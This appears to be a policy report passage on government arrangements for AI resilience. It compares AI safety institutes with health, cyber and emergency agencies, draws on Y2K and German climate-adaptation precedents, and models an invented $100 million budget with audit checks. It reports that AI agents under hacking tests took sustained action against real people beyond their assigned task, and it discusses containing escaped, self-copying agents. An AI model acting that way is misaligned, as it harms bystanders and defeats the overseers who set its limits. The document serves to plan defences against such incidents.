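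### What they have done for resilience

These bodies have mostly produced work on the models themselves. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes AISI's main publication as a summary of two years of testing that covered cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards and influence on people. Such tests help resilience indirectly. If someone tells a health agency what a new model can do with biology, in a form the agency can use, it has time to check its laboratories.

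AISI also has a team for societal resilience. According to AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, the team began with four subjects: dependence on AI for critical decisions (as when a hospital cannot function without its scheduling agent), emotional dependence on chatbots, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. It studies where people use AI, measures who is vulnerable, builds indicators and tests possible remedies, and it funds outside researchers to do the same. But the team's role is to give evidence and advice, and regulators, companies and public services must put measures in place. By the standard used for climate adaptation, most of this work is research that comes before a policy output.

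The American center's clearest contribution is its part in the voluntary October practices for containing rogue agents. In Europe, the incident reports developers send to the AI Office could become a valuable source of warnings for hospitals and power companies. The office's powers to order changes and impose fines took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use them.

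None of the three has a record of getting hospitals or power companies to prepare better. That was never their main task, but a government should not assume that having an AI institute gives it AI resilience.

### The case against them

Critics can fairly say that these bodies are too small to respond to a crisis. They have nobody to send to a county hospital at night, and even 200 specialists could not visit every hospital in a state under attack. Defenders can reply that emergency agencies already call in outside specialists, but that works only if someone at the institute is on call and knows the people who will telephone. Chatham House's rapid-response teams would provide such staff, but they are still only a proposal.

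Political exposure is a more serious problem, at least in the United States. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials from the center would move to the White House to work under Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to the White House.

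Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the center would gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the president's new force will include the vice president and the treasury secretary. Such a group could act on a warning faster than a small office in the Commerce Department, but hospitals would benefit little from the tests if only the White House saw the results.

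Politics has weakened the American host agencies as well as dedicated AI bodies, but a small center can lose its direction when three people leave.

Dependence on developers is harder to answer. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers," and it has no legal power to do so. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. An institute that embarrassed a developer might lose early access to that developer's next model, and officials know this when they decide what to publish.

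METR's experience shows the value and limits of relying on companies' goodwill. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. No host agency has published anything comparable. But for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and still published its main conclusions, but readers could not check the missing evidence.

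Anthropic's reason may be genuine, since details of how a company speeds up its research are very valuable to competitors. A public body with legal access and a duty of secrecy would work better here than voluntary agreements, because it could see everything and still protect trade secrets. Only the EU office has such powers, and it has to show that it can attract people skilled enough to use them.

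Specialist bodies can also cause incidents. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had taken sustained action against real people, outside the task it had given them. The institute had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. On October 1, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most testing, and acknowledged support from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute knew more about how the agents might behave, but still benefited from the older agency's experience in securing networks.

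### Channels between countries

An AI agent that attacks hospitals in one country may use a model developed in a second country and run on computers in a third. Responders then need a foreign official who can reach the developer quickly.

Health and cyber agencies already have staff who handle urgent international warnings. The International Health Regulations require each member country to keep an office that the World Health Organization can reach at any time, and to report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime must have a contact available day and night. These officials could pass on a warning about an AI-assisted pathogen or an AI-run intrusion, but they probably could not evaluate a report that a model had copied itself.

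AI institutes have closer technical ties but fewer routines for emergencies. In 2026, AISI agreed to share research findings and testing methods with its Australian counterpart, and it also made an agreement with the German government. Such agreements mean that specialists in different countries know one another before an incident, but they don't by themselves ensure that anyone is on duty overnight.

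The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that Washington says "SI" where Beijing says "AI." Neither quoted passage names an agency to staff the channel or defines an incident. The two countries were still developing the channel on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). They meant it for serious incidents involving either country's models, and also planned to exchange good testing practices.

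The choice of staff will affect what the channel can do. Diplomats or White House aides could reassure the other side that an AI-run attack was not an act of war, but they would need technical staff with them to say which model was responsible and whether its developer had stopped it. CAISSI would be the obvious American source of technical staff, but it is small and has no permanent director. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Regular exchanges about testing could build that habit, because the same people would talk every month about less sensitive matters than an attack.

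Both governments would also be reluctant to use the channel, because reporting an escaped agent reveals a failure at one of the country's most valuable companies and perhaps something about what that company's unreleased models can do. They are therefore more likely to report incidents that the other country would soon notice anyway.

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, 2026, six countries and ten companies also promised to share alerts about serious incidents. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not ("AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth," The Next Web, November 2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. If one of Google's agents disrupted French hospitals, French officials could not rely on the call, because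 Google did not sign it. They could still rely on the AI Act's reporting duty, which binds developers whether or not they signed the call.

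## Designing a mixed arrangement and testing whether it works

Host agencies can treat patients and rebuild networks but cannot test models, and specialist AI bodies can test models but cannot make a hospital rehearse. A government will therefore usually need both, and has to decide which should do what. It can take one function at a time, such as warning hospitals or testing models, and ask three questions:

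1. Does an existing agency already do most of it? A workable cutoff is that the addition would be smaller than the team it joins.
2. Can outsiders measure the agency's performance? They should be able to tell good work from bad within a year, without waiting for a disaster.
3. Is the agency likely to be stable for as long as the government is planning? A warning sign would be the loss of more than a fifth of its staff or real budget in three years, or a serious plan to abolish it or change its mission.

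The answers point to four arrangements:

| | Measurable and stable | Only one of the two | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A host does most of it** | Legal duty on the host | Earmark in the host | Dedicated unit inside a host |
| **No host does most of it** | Dedicated unit inside a host | Separate dedicated unit | Separate dedicated unit |

A legal duty suits an agency that already has the staff and powers, provided outsiders can see whether it has complied. If they cannot judge the results, an earmark can at least protect the money and staff hours. An earmark also helps when the work is measurable but the host agency is unstable, because it sets aside a definite sum that a court can protect or a legislature can transfer. If the host is unstable and nobody can judge its work, the specialists need their own director and budget line so that the government can move the whole team elsewhere.

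If no host agency does the work yet, it needs a new team. A stable host can offer that team lawyers, secure offices and contacts with hospitals. But if the host is unstable, or its managers could divert the team without anyone noticing, the team is safer outside the agency.

Here is how the rule might work for a country with a steady health ministry and a cyber agency that has recently lost a third of its staff:

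| Function | Host does most? | Measurable? | Stable? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating patients through a week without computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legal duty |
| Warning hospitals about AI-run intrusions | Yes | Yes | No | Earmark |
| Preparing outbreak analysts for AI-assisted pathogens | Yes | No | Yes | Earmark |
| Turning developers' incident reports into health warnings | No | Yes | Yes | Unit inside a host |
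| Testing models before release | No | No | Either | Separate unit |

The answers differ between countries. In the United States, where the CDC's budget is under threat, the outbreak analysts would probably need their own unit inside the CDC or a steadier agency.

The cutoffs are matters of judgment, and nobody has tested the rule. Sorting work by function can also split one hospital attack among five offices, whose work somebody then has to connect. Two earlier attempts to combine specialists with existing agencies show how such an arrangement can work and how quickly it can end.

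### Five climate officers in Northern Hesse

Runhaar and colleagues give Northern Hesse, a mostly rural part of central Germany, as an example of mixing dedicated and mainstreamed adaptation. The federal research ministry paid for five climate adaptation officers there from 2009 to 2013. The regional council employed them, but most worked in the district administrations, close to the towns where projects would happen. They were supposed to put adaptation on those offices' agendas and pass information between officials and scientists.

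*Leadership within regional climate change adaptation networks* (Stiller and Meijerink, 2015) describes how the first months went badly. Some officials saw no urgency in a region without a coast, and others said they had been doing adaptation for years as water management. Officials wanted exact predictions of local effects, which the scientists could not give. The officers were recent graduates with little or no experience of public administration. The program paid their salaries but did not fund the projects they were meant to start.

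The officers made more progress when they stopped trying to build new networks and used existing ones. They also talked more about health, because officials who cared little about climate projections did care about old and sick people dying in heatwaves. The officer at the regional council helped add a check of adaptation needs to the regional land-use plan, so that planners could protect farmland likely to have enough water in 40 or 50 years. Other work included a bus shelter with a roof that reflects sunlight, a campaign about diseases spread by ticks and mosquitoes, and a traveling exhibition with four museums. The officers had some part in at least seven of the program's eight main projects, though in several they mostly found partners and handled publicity.

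When the federal money ended in June 2013, none of the administrations paid to continue the posts. One interviewee described their attitude as "if someone funds these positions, then we will take them." Two of the five officers stayed on in changed roles, working on adaptation within fields such as land-use planning or health. No other German region in the program had copied the idea.

It is hard to say how much the officers achieved. The program set them no concrete goals, so its official evaluation covered how they worked rather than what changed. Stiller and Meijerink interviewed two scientists and the officers' coordinator but could not interview the officers. The interviewees thought awareness had risen and the subject would stay on the agenda, but they were all connected to the project.

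A government that places AI specialists in hospital regulators or emergency offices could avoid some of these problems by hiring people who already know how such offices work and giving each a budget for drills and equipment. It could also make the host agency pay a growing share of the salary, perhaps a fifth more each year, so that an agency that didn't intend to keep the post would have to say so early.

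### The Year 2000 council

The American effort against the Year 2000 (Y2K) computer problem had far more political power behind it. *Executive Order 13073* (Clinton, 1998) created a council but no new agency. An assistant to the president led the council, which had a representative from every department. Each representative needed enough authority to commit their agency's resources. The order also required agency heads to give the problem their highest priority and to lend staff and other support to the chair on request.

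The chair, John Koskinen, told Congress that the council would not replace or duplicate other bodies' work, Government Executive (1998) reported. Koskinen (2020) recalled asking for representatives who could make decisions without checking with headquarters, because there was no time for that. The council identified 25 areas where failures would hurt the country, such as electricity, finance and water treatment. In each, the federal agency that already dealt with the industry helped to lead a working group. Companies feared that sharing information with competitors might bring antitrust charges and that they might be sued if the information they gave was wrong, so the council got Congress to pass a law limiting those risks. AI developers and hospitals would need similar protection to share details of a failing AI agent.

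Funding for Year 2000 repairs was mainstreamed at first, then supplemented with an earmark. Agencies initially had to redirect funds meant for new computer projects, and Koskinen opposed paying for repairs through a separate account, according to Nextgov's *Council chair to be 'facilitator'* (1998). But in October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds that agencies could use only for this problem. The White House's *11th Quarterly Report* later put agencies' expected total spending at $8.38 billion, so the emergency funds equaled about 40 percent of it. Koskinen said the money was a great help with problems that agencies discovered late, and the Treasury said it could not have fixed some critical systems without it.

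GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that the share of the main agencies' critical systems that were ready for the date change rose from 21 percent in May 1997 to 99.9 percent in December 1999. Auditors checked the work as it progressed, issuing more than 200 reports at the Defense Department alone. The department also ran 31 major tests that followed information through whole chains of systems. A few systems still failed when the year changed, including an intelligence satellite's ground station and wind-shear alerts at eight sites, but none of the failures did serious damage.

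The council cannot take all the credit, because agencies had started work before it existed. Some people concluded afterwards that the danger had been exaggerated. The failures that occurred show that the defect was real, but they don't show how much harm it would have done if agencies had prepared less.

The council also had a dedicated unit inside a host agency. *Executive Order 13127* (Clinton, 1999) placed an Information Coordination Center in the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Koskinen explained in *The Interview* that existing emergency centers were built for disasters in one area and could not handle reports from 180 countries and every state at once. Taking one over would also have made it unavailable for any other emergency. An AI agent attacking hospitals in twenty states would create the same two problems.

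Almost none of this structure survived. The council closed at the end of March 2000, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000), and the White House budget office dismantled the $50 million center that May. Security officials had wanted to use the center against cyberattacks, and three companies that helped build it, AT&T, Cisco and KPMG, offered to run it for a year if the government hosted it. Instead, FEMA got about $4 million worth of the center's equipment, including 300 computers, according to *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* (Britt and Dorobek, 2000). The center's director called the closure a missed "golden opportunity" (Dorobek, 2000, *Y2K center director laments what might have been*).

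Sally Katzen of the budget office replied that the center had succeeded through partnerships, which did not depend on "real estate, swivel chairs and modular desks." Koskinen agreed. The critics also credited the partnerships, but feared that they would fade without a place to meet.

The agencies kept more from the effort than the White House did. According to Koskinen, none had a complete list of its computer systems beforehand, and many found their new lists useful afterwards. They also kept contingency plans and testing methods, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it was better prepared for several emergencies at once. GAO took these accounts from the agencies without checking them. It also found that no one had maintained the same focused leadership across government.

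The budget office objected that Y2K had been much simpler than computer security because it had a fixed deadline and the threat did not keep changing. The same objection applies to AI. A temporary council could still help a government through the first year or two of preparing for AI incidents, but another office would have to take over its contacts and exercises before it closed.

### Dividing $100 million a year

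Suppose a government has $100 million a year for AI resilience and divides it as follows (all figures are invented).

| Part | $ million a year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Earmark in the cyber agency | 22 | Warnings about AI-run attacks, responders trained to contain agents |
| Earmark in the health agency | 22 | Recovery drills at hospitals, analysts for AI-assisted pathogens |
| Earmark in the emergency agency | 11 | Plans, fallback communications, patient transfers |
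| Technical unit | 30 | Model testing, incident investigation, contacts at developers |
| Coordination and exercises | 10 | A small council's staff, liaison officers in each host, unannounced drills |
| Audit | 5 | Checks on hours, money and finished measures |

At $400,000 per specialist, the technical unit could employ 75 people, enough to run seven ten-person investigations or tests at once. If a yearly drill for one group of hospitals costs $2 million, the whole health earmark would cover eleven groups. A government with hundreds of hospitals would have to make most of them pay for their own drills, which is another reason for a legal duty.

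The two alternatives are to put all $100 million into the three hosts' base budgets, in the same proportions, or to give it all to one AI agency. Assume that 90 percent of audited, earmarked money reaches its purpose, compared with 70 percent of money in a base budget, the figure used in the earlier model of how long funding lasts. Money for the dedicated agency and for coordination all reaches its purpose, and audit does not itself count as resilience spending. Useful spending each year is then:

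- Mixed: 0.9 × 55 + 30 + 10 = $89.5 million
- All mainstreamed: 0.7 × 100 = $70 million
- All dedicated: $100 million

In this scenario, new leaders at the cyber agency, one of the hosts, move its AI staff to other work at the start of the third year. Under the mixed arrangement, auditors notice and the legislature moves the earmark, but two years of useful work, worth $40 million, are lost in the meantime. If the money was in the base budget, nobody notices, and the loss is $28 million a year for three years.

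**If the technical unit is abolished**, also at the start of the third year, the mixed arrangement loses $90 million by the end of the fifth and the all-dedicated one loses $300 million. The all-mainstreamed arrangement loses nothing because it has no technical unit.

Halfway through the second year, an AI agent disables hospitals in several regions. With no preparation, the incident would cause $1 billion in losses, within the range of millions to billions of dollars that Jackson cites for plausible AI incidents. Of this, $600 million comes from disrupted care and slow recovery, and $400 million from the agent's spread to more hospitals before anyone stops it. Every $10 million of useful spending by the hosts cuts the losses from disrupted care by 3 percent. A working technical unit of any size halves the losses from spread, because extra specialists do not make a developer respond faster.

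| $ million | Mixed | All mainstreamed | All dedicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful spending over five years, no shock | 448 | 350 | 500 |
| Same, cyber agency redirected | 408 | 266 | 500 |
| Same, technical unit abolished | 358 | 350 | 200 |
| Same, both | 318 | 266 | 200 |
| Losses avoided in the year-two incident | 334 | 189 | 200 |

The dedicated agency spends the most on its purpose as long as it survives. The mixed arrangement has higher expected spending only if the dedicated agency's chance of being abolished by the third year is above 25 percent, or about 13 percent a year. But the incident shows that spending helps less in an attack on hospitals when the body doing the spending cannot make hospitals rehearse.

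The incident result depends heavily on the assumption that hosts and specialists cannot do each other's work. If the unit cut the losses from spread by less than about 14 percent, the all-mainstreamed arrangement would avoid more losses than the mixed one. The all-dedicated arrangement would outperform the mixed one only if its larger agency could prevent more than 83 percent of those losses from spread. A government that expects most AI incidents to resemble ordinary ransomware should therefore give the hosts more than $55 million, and one that mainly fears escaped agents should give them less.

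The numbers also leave out two problems with the mixed arrangement. The host agencies would be less effective if the unit closed, because they would lose their source of advice. Dividing the money between the hosts and the unit would protect little of it if one administration weakened both, as in the United States.

### Four checks

The $5 million for audit should pay for evidence of what the hosts have done, since nearly every agency can produce a plan. Four measures cover most of it:

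| Check | How to calculate it | Failing result in a half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | Hours spent on AI work, divided by hours reserved for it | Below 70% |
| Finished measures | Measures that an inspector has seen working, divided by all those due by that date | Below 50% |
| Time to reach a developer | Minutes from a hospital's call to a person who can cut off the agent, in an unannounced exercise | Over 60 minutes in more than a third of exercises |
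| Money traced | Share of sampled spending that auditors can follow to AI staff, equipment or drills | Below 80% |

The thresholds are starting points that a government should adjust after a year of results.

Managers can manipulate each figure. They can record ordinary incident work as AI work, so auditors should compare timesheets with case records and talk to some staff. They can drop difficult measures from the plan, so the list of required measures must be fixed in advance. If 40 hospitals must rehearse a week without computers and 12 have done so, the result is 30 percent, even if the agency later decides that only 15 hospitals were a priority. Auditors can trace money most easily if they pick the payments themselves.

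The developer test should involve different companies and take place at night and on holidays as well as during office hours. For a health or emergency agency, the test could measure the time until the technical unit's duty officer gives usable advice, because it would be wasteful for every host to keep its own contacts at every developer.

A few exercises are weak evidence that an arrangement works. An agency that reaches developers in time in only 60 percent of cases has a 22 percent chance of passing three tests in a row. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, five passes out of five are still consistent with a true success rate as low as 55 percent. Ten out of ten raises that lower bound to 74 percent. The test calls are inexpensive, so a government could easily make ten a year.

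### When work should leave a host

Moving work is expensive, and the merger that created the Department of Homeland Security shows why it should not be done casually. A host should therefore lose work only after repeated failure. A sensible rule is to move the work if the host fails at least two of the four checks in each of two consecutive half-year reviews.

Suppose that a good host has a 10 percent chance of failing any one check through bad luck, and a poor host has a 60 percent chance. If the failures are independent, the outcomes are:

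| Rule for removing the work | Good host loses it in the first year | Poor host loses it in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one failure in either review | 57% | 99.9% |
| Two failures in either review | 10% | 97% |
| Two failures in both reviews | 0.3% | 67% |

In practice, failures tend to occur together, since an agency short of staff will probably miss both its hours and its drills. A good host would therefore lose the work somewhat more often than the last row implies. The strict rule also leaves a poor host in charge for at least a year, which may be too long with AI. A government could shorten the review period to three months, or allow an earlier exit if the host's mission changes by law or a third of its AI staff leave.

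Someone other than the host agency or the technical unit that might inherit the work needs to make the decision. The auditors could report to the legislature, which would have written the earmark so that the money and posts can move without a new law. The current answers to the three questions should then determine where the work goes. If the cyber agency is failing because its leaders have a new mission, the posts could go to the health agency or the technical unit. If it is failing because hospitals ignore its advice, moving the posts will not help, and the hospitals need a legal duty to follow that advice.

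Work can also move out of the technical unit. If ordinary security teams learn to contain misbehaving agents reliably, the unit should hand that job to them and concentrate on newer problems. It should first pass on its contacts and run a joint exercise with the team taking over, as the government could have done before it dismantled the Y2K center.

### How a successful exercise can mislead

An exercise can go well because it tested the easy part. Kathy Hsu's October 2026 FedScoop commentary, *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?*, describes an imaginary case in which a security team detects an intruder using stolen passwords. The analyst doesn't know who may approve disabling the account, the manager of the affected service wants to know what would stop working, and the warning sent to a federal partner lacks necessary technical details. The participants would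 still pass if they counted an alert as success. Hsu recommends agreeing beforehand on what counts as success, timing each handoff, and recording which systems the exercise left out.

The choice of participants can mislead just as much. Suppose 10 of 40 hospitals volunteer for a drill and 90 percent of them pass, while only 30 percent of the others would have. The published pass rate would be 90 percent, but the rate for all 40 would be 45 percent. Choosing hospitals at random would solve this, provided they could not decline.

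Similarly, a cyber agency that writes its own scenarios will tend to choose an intrusion, which it knows how to handle, over a malfunctioning scheduling agent. Repeating one scenario also teaches staff how to handle that particular scenario. If the time to reach a developer falls from three hours to 40 minutes over four identical drills, the reason may only be that staff now know one engineer's phone number. The technical unit should write some of the scenarios and keep them secret.

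Even an unannounced drill doesn't test the hardest decision, which is whether to shut down a model that people are using. A developer's engineer may readily agree to a pretend shutdown, but a real one could cut off thousands of paying customers and other hospitals that rely on the same model. Exercises can be more realistic if they include the executive who would have to approve the shutdown and a list of the services that would stop. Participants can also carry out some steps for real. For example, a hospital can restore a copy of its records from backup instead of telling an observer that it could.

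Hsu points out that when an exercise exposes a weakness, closing the repair ticket shows only that somebody acted on it. The same test has to be run again to show whether the fix worked. When a government judges a host agency, it should give the second result more weight than the first, because an agency that loses money for every fault it finds will soon design exercises that find none.
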